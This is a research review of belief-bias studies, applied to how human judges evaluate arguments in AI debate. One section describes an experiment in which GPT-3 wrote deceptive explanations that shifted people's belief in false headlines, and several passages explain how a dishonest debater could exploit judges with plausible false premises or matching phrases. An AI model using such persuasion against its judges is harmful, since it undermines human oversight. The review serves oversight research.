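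This is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the 1983 table, but there could still be a small effect. Trippas and his co-workers ran 13 of the 22 studies, and Dube, Rotello and Heit ran eight between them, so nearly all the data came from two groups that took part in the dispute. All but one of the studies drew on the same 16 argument forms.

### A lower threshold or a stronger impression

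People may accept more arguments for believable conclusions because they require less evidence for them, or because a believable conclusion makes the same argument seem stronger. The standard signal detection model cannot distinguish these explanations, because making valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount has the same effect on acceptance as lowering the threshold.

*A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017) varied which arguments people saw to test whether believable conclusions merely make arguments seem stronger. In the first experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The premises contained a nonsense word, as in "No beers are krabbers", to limit the influence of beliefs about the premises.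 If believability only made arguments seem stronger, each group in the second experiment should have adjusted its threshold for accepting arguments to the ones it saw, and the two groups should have accepted similar shares.

The group with believable conclusions accepted more arguments than the other group, both valid (82% versus 75%) and invalid (58% versus 34%). Stephens and colleagues inferred that the threshold for calling an argument valid had moved. In their later journal article, *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) say that people need less evidence to call a syllogism valid when its conclusion is believable. Their inference depends on people adjusting their thresholds to the range of arguments in front of them. Participants who arrived with a fixed idea of how strong an argument should be could have produced the same result without changing it.

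Applying the simple formula to the published percentages gives these values of d′:

| Experiment | Believable: valid / invalid accepted | d′ | Unbelievable: valid / invalid accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, first (24 people) | 92% / 92% | 0.0 | 46% / 8% | 1.3 |
| Evans and colleagues, second (64 people) | 86% / 66% | 0.7 | 62% / 13% | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues, third (32 people) | 91% / 67% | 0.9 | 53% / 6% | 1.6 |
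| Stephens and colleagues, mixed conclusions (38 people) | 83% / 56% | 0.8 | 71% / 37% | 0.9 |
| Stephens and colleagues, separate groups (79 people) | 82% / 58% | 0.7 | 75% / 34% | 1.1 |

In every row, d′ is higher for unbelievable conclusions. But when Stephens and colleagues fitted their full model, which also used the confidence ratings, requiring equal sensitivity for believable and unbelievable conclusions made the fit no worse in either experiment, while requiring equal thresholds made it much worse. Average acceptance rates from tests of debate judges could likewise suggest a change in reasoning that a fuller analysis does not confirm.

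### Explanations of belief bias

Evans and colleagues suggested several explanations in 1983. One, now called selective scrutiny, is that people accept a believable conclusion without checking the argument and examine the logic only when they disagree with the conclusion. This would explain why participants in the first experiment accepted 92% of valid arguments and 92% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. It fits the other two experiments less well, because participants in those accepted valid arguments clearly more often than invalid ones even when they believed the conclusion.

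In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare selective scrutiny with another explanation, misinterpreted necessity. On this account, people do check the logic but do not fully understand that a conclusion has to be true, not merely possible, given the premises. The premises of the invalid cigarette argument leave open whether some addictive things are not cigarettes. A person who notices this should answer "invalid", but may feel free to answer from general knowledge instead.

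According to mental-model theory, people picture a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion fits. If it fits and is believable, they stop. If it fits but is unbelievable, they look for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In selective processing, an account that draws on Evans, Handley and Harper's *Necessity, possibility and belief*, people start from the conclusion and try to confirm it if it is believable or refute it if it is not. Which they try makes little difference when the argument is valid, because no counterexample exists. When the argument is invalid, only someone trying to refute it is likely to find the flaw.

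Another possible explanation is that the unbelievable conclusions were only mildly unbelievable. When other students rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale, they put the believable ones near the top but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. Belief may therefore have pushed people harder towards accepting invalid arguments than towards rejecting valid ones.

All four psychological theories predict that people will distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion is unbelievable. This difference was the main observation the theories were meant to explain, but the meta-analysis found no such difference in general. An older theory predicted the opposite, that people would reason worse about unbelievable material because it is harder to hold in mind. The meta-analysis doesn't support that theory as a description of people in general either.

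But an average of zero could hide opposite effects in different people. Trippas and colleagues checked for this in one of the 22 studies, in which 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each of its three questions has a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The tempting answer is 5 days, but the right answer is 100. The researchers called the 111 people who answered at least one question correctly "analytic" and the other 71 "intuitive".

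The analytic group had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, while the intuitive group had 0.49 and 0.55. With an ideally placed threshold and equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the analytic group would be right about 75% of the time for unbelievable conclusions and 68% for believable ones. The intuitive group would be right about 60% of the time for both. Better reasoners may therefore search for counterexamples as mental-model theory describes, but mainly when they disbelieve the conclusion. The division into groups was crude, and Trippas and colleagues thought the results were a reason to revise the theories, not discard them.

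Similarly, Trippas, Handley and Verde found in an earlier paper, *The SDT model of belief bias*, that believability changed accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* adds that the change appeared in people of higher cognitive ability and when participants had unlimited time.

Cognitive ability does not reliably protect people from belief bias either. In their 2014 experiment with 76 students, Trippas, Handley and Verde found a smaller change in threshold among those who scored higher on a reasoning test with abstract patterns (about 0.4, compared with about 1.1 for lower scorers). But Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people with more working memory reasoned better overall without showing less belief bias.

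### What a shifted threshold does to a debate verdict

People can detect validity, but only modestly better than chance. In the first experiment by Stephens and colleagues, participants classified about 65% of the arguments correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. In an online experiment in the 2018 paper, participants had to pick the one valid syllogism from a set of two or four. The syllogisms used letters instead of familiar categories, so belief could not mislead anyone. Participants chose correctly 64% of the time from two syllogisms and 38% from four.

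At this level of skill, a change in threshold can decide which debater the judge's assessment helps. Suppose the imaginary person with a d′ of 1 judges a debate where the truth is surprising, so that the honest debater offers a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion and the opponent offers an invalid argument for a believable one. The judge would accept each argument 69% of the time, so the honest debater would gain no advantage from having the valid argument. If the truth were believable, the judge would accept the honest debater's argument 93% of the time and the opponent's 31%. In the 1983 experiment, people accepted the invalid argument for a believable conclusion twice as often as the valid argument for an unbelievable one. Participants in the mixed experiment by Stephens and colleagues did better, accepting the invalid argument 56% of the time and the valid one 71%.

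These tests ask people to judge one argument at a time, whereas a debate judge can compare two. Trippas, Verde and Handley, in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms together, asked which was valid, and found no evidence of belief bias. Belief did have an effect when people could see only one set of premises at a time, so keeping both arguments in view may help. However, debaters defend opposing answers, and the judge will usually find one answer easier to believe. A judge who accepts weaker arguments for that answer could still favour it in a direct comparison.

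Whether belief affects the threshold or sensitivity also determines what an organiser can do about it. If it affects only the threshold, the judge still has the information needed to do better. In the example with a d′ of 1, the judge is right about 62% of the time when conclusions are believable. Raising the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves would increase this to 69%. An organiser who collects confidence ratings on test arguments could estimate how far the threshold moves and allow for it. No threshold would take this judge above 69%, though, without better reasoning or easier arguments. The results for the analytic group also suggest that judges chosen for their ability may be less good at finding flaws in arguments they agree with.

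A judge's explanation may not reveal which kind of error occurred. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, 29 people whose explanations were recorded accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both premises. Only 1 of the 19 who rejected it did so. The people who mentioned the premises may have reasoned from them, or they may have decided first and then looked for a respectable justification. A person's first answer also did little to predict their second. In the third experiment, each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

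Presentation can also affect sensitivity. In the 2014 experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde, half of the participants read the arguments in pale grey italic script. Their sensitivity was 0.51, compared with 0.92 for those who read a plain font. Some earlier researchers had expected the extra effort of reading a difficult font to improve reasoning.

A judge can also get the right answer without following the logic. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, review evidence that people respond to whether the words of the conclusion match those of the premises. For example, people regularly accept arguments like "If the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared", which is invalid because the cancer might have been cured in some other way. They usually reject equally invalid arguments whose parts do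 not match. Matching often coincides with validity in ordinary test material, so a test can overestimate how well someone reasons. Matching is a misleading guide to the accusation "Anyone who lied knew of the sale before Tuesday; Mara knew before Tuesday; so Mara lied", which is invalid even though every phrase in the conclusion appears in the premises. A test for debate judges should include invalid arguments with matching parts, and should separately cover everyday arguments that are not meant to be strictly valid.

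## When the false statement is a premise

Most studies of belief bias vary whether people believe the conclusion. A dishonest debater has more use for a false premise, because any valid argument for a wrong answer must contain one, such as the accuser's claim that Mara knew of the sale before Tuesday. A false premise is also safer for the debater than an invalid step, because a careful judge can find an invalid step without reading the story.

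### A filter for disbelief

In *Reasoning from False Premises*, Thompson (1996) gave participants problems with believable, unbelievable or neutral premises and believable or unbelievable conclusions. Participants accepted a conclusion more often when its premises were believable than when they were unbelievable or neutral. This was true of both valid and invalid arguments, and the believability of the premises did not interact with validity. Thompson suggested that people first work through the logic, then filter out conclusions that are unbelievable or that rest on unbelievable premises.

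The effect is easier to accept than the order of events, because people could give much the same answers if they set a lower threshold for accepting arguments with believable premises before looking at the logic.

When the filter operates, it responds to what the judge disbelieves, which may differ from what is false. Suppose the judge has read the story and knows that Mara learned of the sale on Wednesday. The accuser's argument passes the logical check, but the filter stops it because the judge knows the premise is false. Rejecting a valid argument would be an error in a laboratory test, but here it gives the right verdict. But debate is meant to help judges who have not read the story. Such a judge has no reason to doubt the premise, since people often hear family news early, so the filter lets through both the premise and the accusation.

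Plausibility is some guide to truth, so the filter would stop many false premises chosen at random, but debaters choose premises they expect the judge to accept. If a judge would reject 90% of the false premises that could support the accusation, a debater who can think of fifty would still have about five that the judge would accept, and needs only one. The filter can also hurt an honest debater whose evidence is strange but true, such as a letter that spent a week in a neighbour's postbox.

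Thompson's result for neutral premises suggests that people do not automatically accept claims they have no opinion about. Judges may therefore hesitate to accept a bare claim about an unfamiliar story, which gives a debater a reason to surround the claim with familiar detail.

*A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* proposes that people accept a false conclusion more easily when the premises are clearly false than when they are fairly believable. The proposed explanation is that people must suppress what they know about the premises to reason logically, and that this is easier when the premises are obviously false. If so, a test full of absurd premises would overestimate how well judges follow arguments from plausible false premises.

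### When the argument affects judgements of truth

Belief influences judgements of validity, and validity also influences judgements of believability. In *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011) asked people to judge either whether a conclusion followed from the premises or whether it was believable. A typical argument was "If it is raining then the street is dry; it is raining; so the street is dry." The right answers are "valid" and "unbelievable". Someone judging believability can ignore the premises, since everyone knows that rain makes streets wet.

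In all five experiments, participants failed to ignore the property they weren't asked to judge. Validity affected judgements of believability more than believability affected judgements of validity. In the first experiment, some people judged validity and others judged believability. In others, a cue told participants which to judge, either before the problem or when the conclusion appeared. The fifth used a range of simple and more complex arguments. In the later experiments, judging believability also took longer than judging validity. This was surprising because a standard explanation of belief bias is that belief supplies a quick answer, which slower logical thinking may or may not correct.

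In a follow-up, *The logic-bias effect* (Howarth, Handley and Walsh, 2015), some participants called out a random number every second while they judged the arguments. This distraction harmed their judgements of both validity and believability, which suggests that judging believability takes effort too. Some people also seem to have answered the wrong question. In the first experiment, 17 of the 90 participants got fewer than half of the problems right when logic and belief conflicted, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. An organiser who asks judges to assess truth and validity separately should check that they are doing so.

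Whether belief interferes with judging logic or logic interferes with judging belief may depend on how hard the logic is. *When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016) reports two experiments that tested this, with 45 and 84 students. Each student judged 64 arguments, half for validity and half for believability, and learned which question to answer only when the conclusion appeared.

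The first experiment used two valid forms and invalid variants of them. Modus ponens is "if p then q; p; so q", and modus tollens is "if p then q; not q; so not p". People find modus tollens harder. The second experiment used simple and complex syllogisms. A simple one was "All drinks are dralys; no dralys are beers; so no beers are drinks." A complex one was "No boats are stamuses; some yachts are stamuses; so some yachts are not boats." Both are valid but have unbelievable conclusions. The table gives the share of correct answers and the typical response time.

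| Arguments | Question | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Believable? | 93%, 4.4 s | 63%, 4.6 s | 30 points |
| Modus ponens | Valid? | 97%, 4.2 s | 73%, 4.5 s | 24 points |
| Modus tollens | Believable? | 91%, 4.7 s | 67%, 5.1 s | 24 points |
| Modus tollens | Valid? | 86%, 4.7 s | 69%, 4.9 s | 17 points |
| Simple syllogisms | Believable? | 87%, 8.0 s | 73%, 8.3 s | 14 points |
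| Simple syllogisms | Valid? | 90%, 9.1 s | 72%, 10.3 s | 18 points |
| Complex syllogisms | Believable? | 85%, 8.3 s | 76%, 8.3 s | 9 points |
| Complex syllogisms | Valid? | 71%, 11.7 s | 50%, 12.0 s | 21 points |

Conflict harmed judgements of believability more with modus ponens, but harmed judgements of validity more with complex syllogisms, where students did no better than guessing. For the two kinds of argument in between, the differences were too small to be reliable. Trippas and colleagues concluded that people start processing logic and belief at the same time, and that whichever is simpler to work out interferes more with the other.

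The support for this conclusion is uneven. Within each experiment, the patterns for easier and harder arguments did not differ significantly (p = 0.06 and p = 0.42). The clearest evidence comes from comparing the two experiments, but they differed in more than difficulty. Response times gave only partial support. Conflict slowed people slightly in both experiments, but in the first they took about as long to judge believability as validity. In the second, they took an average of 8.2 seconds to judge believability and 10.7 seconds to judge validity.

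The wording may have exaggerated the effect in the first experiment. Every problem included the question "Does it follow that...?", even when the student was supposed to judge believability, which could have drawn attention to the logic. The second experiment presented conclusions as plain statements. Conflict still reduced the accuracy of believability judgements, but by 9 to 14 points instead of 24 to 30.

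These students judged statements they already knew to be true or false, such as whether happy children cry. A debate judge usually lacks this knowledge, so the form of an argument might have more influence on what the judge believes. These experiments did not test that.

### The dispute over logical intuition

Some psychologists take these results as evidence of logical intuition, a quick sense of what follows from what. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* presents their argument that if logic always required slow, deliberate thought, it should not interfere with a simple judgement about believability. Other researchers think people are responding to surface features that usually accompany validity.

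To separate the two, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) added invalid arguments that look valid because their parts match, like the one about the tumour and the cancer, in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*. In three experiments, with 113, 137 and 254 participants, apparent validity interfered with judgements of believability as much as real validity did.

If people were using logic, teaching them more of it should weaken the influence of such arguments. Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) taught students why these arguments fail. Their second experiment, with 130 students, had the more thorough lessons, and scores on a test afterwards reached 90%. Before the lessons, students judging validity accepted matching invalid arguments an estimated 93 percentage points more often than non-matching ones. Afterwards the gap was 21 points. But the lessons made no reliable difference when students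 judged believability. Logic may still play a small part, since valid arguments affected believability somewhat more than those that only looked valid.

A similar dispute concerns reports that people like a conclusion more when it follows logically. Singmann, Klauer and Kellen, in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, reproduced this result but found that it disappeared once they controlled for a confounding feature of the problems. Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues, in *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, attributed it to a resemblance between the conclusion and the premises.

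People regularly accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." Researchers normally count this as a conflict between logic and belief, because the argument is invalid but its conclusion is believable. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) point out in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* that someone who feels that the conclusion follows experiences no conflict. That person would notice one only if the same reasoning led to an unbelievable conclusion, as in "All flowers need water; humans need water; so humans are flowers." This could explain why people are sometimes faster and more confident on problems that supposedly involve a conflict.

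Some evidence still supports logical intuition. *Inference complexity and the logic bias effect in conditional reasoning* (Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which logic interfered with belief for some inferences but not others, depending on their complexity. The researchers concluded that intuitive logic has limits even in everyday reasoning. The interference was stronger in people more disposed to analytical thinking, but weaker in those with more working memory.

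The surface-feature explanation is more worrying for a debate organiser, because it means a dishonest debater could make a conclusion seem truer using an invalid argument with matching phrases. If only real validity had this effect, the debater would have to construct a valid argument. The training results also suggest that a judge can learn to assess correctly whether a conclusion follows while the same features still influence whether the judge thinks it is true.

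### Deceptive explanations written by an AI model

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a debate judge's situation by using statements whose truth people might not know. In the main part of this preregistered online experiment, 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false. A parallel part with 610 other participants used trivia statements.

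Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. For some participants, the feedback was only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". For others, the label was followed by "because" and an explanation. Everyone received both honest feedback, which gave the correct label, and deceptive feedback, which gave the wrong one. The researchers told participants at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

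The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. The researchers gave it twelve examples based on journalists' fact-checks, then had it complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." for each headline. They ranked the results by relevance and lack of repetition, and checked the facts and logic themselves. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

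Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The difference is 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones in the results section, but 0.40 for trivia and 0.29 for headlines in the appendix. This comparison was not preregistered. One possible explanation is that first impressions were mostly right, which left deceptive feedback more room to change them. For example, a person who correctly rates a false headline 2 can move only one point further towards the truth, but three points away from it. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that falsehoods may be more novel or more emotional.

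The comparison between labels and explanations avoids this problem. These are the average final ratings that the researchers' regression model implies:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones when they saw only a wrong label, but they rated the false ones higher when the label came with a deceptive explanation.

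The published coefficients can make these effects look larger than they are, because the figures for true headlines are interaction terms that have to be added to the figures for false ones. For a wrong label, the results section lists 0.71 for false headlines and −1.72 for true ones, so a wrong label lowered ratings of true headlines by about one point (0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01). The corresponding figures for the added effect of a deceptive explanation are 0.32 and −0.72.

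The label caused most of the shift in ratings. Adding the explanation moved them only another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. For trivia, a deceptive explanation had no clear effect beyond the label's.

### Valid explanations with false content

Danry and colleagues also compared logically valid and invalid explanations. They called an explanation valid if its being true would guarantee that the AI's label was correct, and invalid if the label's truth didn't depend on it. Each researcher broke the explanations into premises, inferences and conclusions, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

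Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they were invalid than when they were valid (a coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02). In the appendix, deceptive feedback with a valid explanation raises belief in a false headline by 0.92 points. Subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.57 points for an invalid explanation, or about 60% of the effect. The researchers report in their discussion that invalid explanations had no effect on belief in false headlines, but these numbers do not support that.

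For true headlines, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.13). The model's estimated average rating was 2.48 after a valid deceptive explanation and 2.46 after an invalid one. Danry and colleagues infer that it is harder to convince people that something false is true than to make them doubt something true, and that only the harder task requires good logic. If they are right, a debater attacking a true answer could do well without a valid argument. Validity had no clear effect for trivia either.

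By the researchers' definition, a valid explanation of a wrong label must contain a false premise. Participants who believed such an explanation had accepted that premise, and a perfect logician who accepted it would have reached the same wrong conclusion. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This could help with invalid explanations, which were already less persuasive for false headlines, but it wouldn't help with valid ones, because people can only detect a false premise through knowledge or evidence.

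Scores on a three-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test did not significantly change the effect of deceptive feedback. The coefficients for the added effect of explanations were 0.13 for false headlines and 0.25 for true ones (both p = 0.15). The tests were exploratory, so higher scores may still offer modest protection. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation (0.18, p = 0.02), perhaps because they were overconfident.

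People with more trust in AI moved further in the wrong direction when they saw a wrong label alone (0.38 for false headlines, −0.64 for true ones), but trust did not significantly increase the added effect of an explanation. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the feedback could have influenced people's answers about trust.

The evidence on validity is weaker than it looks from the 11,780 observations, because the study used only 28 deceptive explanations. If the researchers divided these evenly between true and false headlines and between valid and invalid logic, each combination had about seven. They also did not write valid and invalid versions of the same explanation, so the valid ones may have been more persuasive because of their topics or because their claims were more plausible.

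The definition of validity is also a problem because it leaves out explanations that support a label without guaranteeing it. Suppose a headline reports that a mayor has resigned, and the explanation is that the mayor's office announced it. The announcement is evidence for the headline but does not guarantee that it is true, since the announcement could be a mistake. If most of the "invalid" explanations were irrelevant, the study shows that people notice irrelevance, which is easier than finding a subtle logical error.

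The experiment also had no opposing debater. Participants saw one AI system's opinion and could not question it, so they had even less help than a judge in a consultancy. In a debate, each side supports a different answer, so the bare labels, which produced most of the effect here, would largely cancel out. An opponent could also point out the false premise.

Whether an opponent's challenge is enough to expose a false premise depends on the evidence available. Danry and colleagues give the invented example of an AI assistant defending the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant names two real manufacturing processes, lyophilisation and chromatography, and blames them for large emissions. An opponent could reply that there is no evidence of significant emissions from either. A judge who knows nothing about vaccine production would need a source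 or a measurement to choose between these two confident, conflicting statements.

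## Judging everyday arguments that are not deductive

Debaters rarely argue in syllogisms. They quote witnesses, cite measurements and compare cases, and none of this guarantees that their conclusions are true. Mara's accuser might say that Mara was the first to hear about every earlier family decision, so she probably heard about the sale early too. The argument is invalid because this time could have been different, but it is still a reason to suspect her. A judge who rejected every invalid argument would reject nearly everything the debaters said.

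### Three questions in place of soundness

Informal logic is the attempt to build a logic for arguments in public debate, law, medicine and personal life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* recounts, it became a field of its own in the last half century. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, two of the philosophers who founded it, replaced the test of soundness with three questions:

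- Are the premises acceptable, so that the judge has good enough reason to believe them?
- Are they relevant, so that believing them should affect how likely the conclusion seems?
- Are they sufficient, so that together they give enough support to accept the conclusion?

Soundness is too strict a standard for everyday arguments because it requires validity. It can also be too lenient, since "Mara lied, so Mara lied" is valid, and sound if she did lie, but gives the judge no reason to think she did. Soundness also requires true premises, but a judge who has not read the story can only decide whether to accept them.

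Suppose the accuser argues, "An estate agent came to the family house on Sunday. Mara visited the house that day. She has always wanted it for herself. So she knew of the sale before Tuesday." The judge needs quotations from the story to accept the premises. If the agent's visit rests on a neighbour's memory, the judge also needs some reason to trust the neighbour. Without the story, it is easier to judge whether a premise is relevant to the conclusion than whether to accept it. Wanting the house might give Mara a motive to lie if she knew about the sale, but it does little to show that she knew.

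The other two premises are relevant but may not be enough. Suppose the judge starts with a 30% belief that Mara knew, and thinks these two facts are three times as likely if she knew as if she didn't. The probability rises to 56%, which is hardly enough to accuse her of lying.

New information can also make an argument's reasons insufficient, but it cannot make a valid argument invalid. If the defender quotes a passage in which Mara leaves at noon and the agent arrives at three, the accuser's argument becomes much weaker, although all its premises are still true. The judge could not have discovered this by studying the argument, because whether the reasons are sufficient depends on what the accuser left out. An opposing debater has an incentive to supply that information, but a consultant does not.

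Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, describe a similar list by the psychologist James Voss and colleagues. It also includes acceptability and relevance, but its third requirement is that the argument address possible counterarguments. In a debate, the opponent raises some of those counterarguments.

### Writing down the hidden premise

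Some philosophers, known as deductivists, reply that everyday arguments are incomplete rather than invalid. People leave out premises that seem obvious, and an analyst can put them back. The accuser's argument becomes valid if it includes the premise "Anyone who visits a house on a day when an estate agent is there learns that day that it is for sale."

The weak step is gone, but the new premise is false because people can visit a house without meeting every other visitor. A narrower premise would be "If an agent came on Sunday and Mara visited that day, then she knew before Tuesday." This is harder to refute, but an analyst can make any argument valid by adding a premise of this kind. A judge who is certain of the stated premises should be 56% sure of the added one, just as they should be of the conclusion, so adding it moves the doubt from the step to a premise without reducing it.

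Writing the premise down still helps, because the opponent can see what to attack and the judge can see what evidence to ask for. But the wording is hard to choose. An unfair opponent could claim the accuser meant that all visitors hear such news, then refute that with one visitor who heard nothing. The accuser may only have meant that visitors usually hear it. That premise is easier to accept, but the argument is then invalid again, because Mara could be an exception.

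"That does not follow" and "you are assuming something false" can be the same objection. Two judges who agree on all the facts might record it differently, one as a bad step and the other as a false premise. To compare their records, an organiser must first decide how to write out the argument.

In the earlier deductive example, the judge could test the step without reading the story. Here, the strength of the step depends on how news travels in Mara's family, so the judge may need evidence about the step as well as the premises.

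### Marking answers without a logical key

Formal logic can't score everyday arguments as it scores syllogisms, so Stanovich and West (1997) used expert ratings as the standard. In their Argument Evaluation Test, participants first gave their opinions on 23 topics. They later read short exchanges, each with an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal, and rated the quality of the rebuttal. Eight philosophy experts rated the same rebuttals. A regression estimated how closely each participant's ratings followed the experts' ratings and how closely they followed the participant's own opinions.

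Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* that participants' own opinions predicted their ratings of arguments more strongly than experts' judgments did, though both had an effect. Participants who followed the experts more closely were less influenced by their own opinions.

Part of this pattern could come from how the regression weights are calculated, so it may be a weaker reason to choose skilled judges than it seems. This kind of weight measures an influence relative to the overall spread of a person's ratings. Strong opinions increase that spread, so a person with strong opinions can get a lower weight for quality than someone else who responds to it just as much.

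Thompson and Evans (2012) gave people syllogisms, a redesigned version of the test, and a task about drawing conclusions from samples. Their beliefs influenced their ratings of everyday arguments, but people who showed more belief bias on one task did not tend to show more on the others. Wolfe and Kurby conclude that findings about syllogisms may not apply to informal arguments. A syllogism test is therefore a doubtful way to find judges who will resist belief bias in a debate.

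Thompson and Evans also found that belief influenced people's ratings more than the reasons they gave for them. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports a similar result. After participants were taught the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples are more reliable, belief bias disappeared when they wrote a justification but remained when they used a rating scale. A debate verdict is closer to a rating than to a written justification, so judges' written explanations could make their verdicts look less biased than they are.

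### Testing relevance on its own

Wolfe and Kurby simplified the task by asking only about relevance. In three experiments, 40, 118 and 173 students read one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is effective discipline and whether television violence causes real violence. They answered "acceptable" if the reason supported the claim and "flawed" if it did not. One flawed argument was that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

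Participants found even this difficult. In the first experiment, their average sensitivity (d′) on the television topic was 0.82 for arguments denying the link and 0.45 for arguments asserting it. With an ideally placed threshold, they would have answered correctly about 66% and 59% of the time, respectively.

Students were more likely to accept an argument when they believed its claim, whether or not the reason was relevant. Their ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, measured as d′, did not differ reliably between claims they believed and claims they disbelieved. This matches the meta-analysis of syllogisms, but the experiments could have missed a small difference because each student's d′ for one side of a topic came from only five sound and five unsound arguments.

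In the second experiment, students with no strong opinion were no better at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones than students who believed or disbelieved the claim. In the third, students who scored higher on questions from a law school admission test had higher sensitivity (correlations of 0.21 to 0.29), but showed about as much bias as the others. One hint of the pattern that Stanovich and West had reported appeared in the second and third experiments, where students with higher sensitivity were less biased about arguments in favour of spanking, but not about arguments against it or arguments about television.

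The materials also show how hard it is to separate relevance from acceptability. One argument for spanking cited methodologically sound studies showing that it reduces aggression. Wolfe and Kurby counted this argument as sound because such studies would support the claim. A student who doubted that the studies existed might answer "flawed" despite the instructions, and opponents of spanking would be more likely to doubt it. But these doubts probably do not explain the whole result. They would mostly affect the sound arguments, because students could see that the sex of television characters was irrelevant without disputing what the argument said about it. Doubts of this kind would therefore have lowered sensitivity for disbelieved claims.

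### Political arguments of a more realistic length

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) used arguments more like those on social media. Participants rated eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read one argument about each claim and rated the argument's quality.

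In the first two experiments of *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), the good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Another 49 people, mostly Democrats, had compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their beliefs affected their ratings more than argument quality did. According to Deans-Browne and colleagues, the effect of belief in the original task was about 2.5 times the effect of quality. Hedrih puts it at roughly three times for the first experiment in the published paper. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were much the same, so the effect of belief was not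 caused by reminding people of their opinions just before they rated the arguments.

The third experiment compared good arguments with two kinds of flawed argument. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe this design in their 2024 paper, which analysed the answers of 152 Americans. Each argument was 75 words long. An inconsistent argument placed a statement opposing its conclusion between statements supporting it. In one example, the statements were that abortion is safe and protects lives, that it promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, and that it protects women's bodily autonomy. The conclusion was that abortion should remain legal. An authority-based argument relied on a public figure's endorsement, such as Joe Biden's support for abortion rights.

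On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points above those based on authority. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.325 points, so ratings differed by about 1.95 points (6 × 0.325) between the two ends of the belief scale.

How the 1.95-point belief effect compares with the effect of quality depends on the type of flawed argument. It is about 1.3 times the gap between good and authority-based arguments, but 2.5 times the gap between good and inconsistent ones. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication with 112 participants, in which the belief effect was 1.2 points and the gap between good and inconsistent arguments was 0.68, a ratio of about 1.8. All these ratios compare people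 at opposite extremes of belief. Quality would look more important if the flawed arguments were worse or the participants more moderate.

The 2024 figures give a rough idea of when a judge's belief could outweigh argument quality in a debate. If the honest debater offers a good argument and the opponent a flawed one, the honest argument loses about 0.35 points and the opponent's gains about 0.30 for each step the judge leans towards the wrong answer.

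| Judge's lean towards the wrong answer | Honest argument's lead over an inconsistent one | Honest argument's lead over an authority-based one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| One step | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Two steps | −0.51 | 0.15 |
| Three steps (the end of the scale) | −1.16 | −0.50 |

An average judge with a slight lean would still prefer the good argument, while one at the end of the scale would prefer either flawed argument to it. This is an extrapolation, because participants rated arguments one at a time instead of choosing between two.

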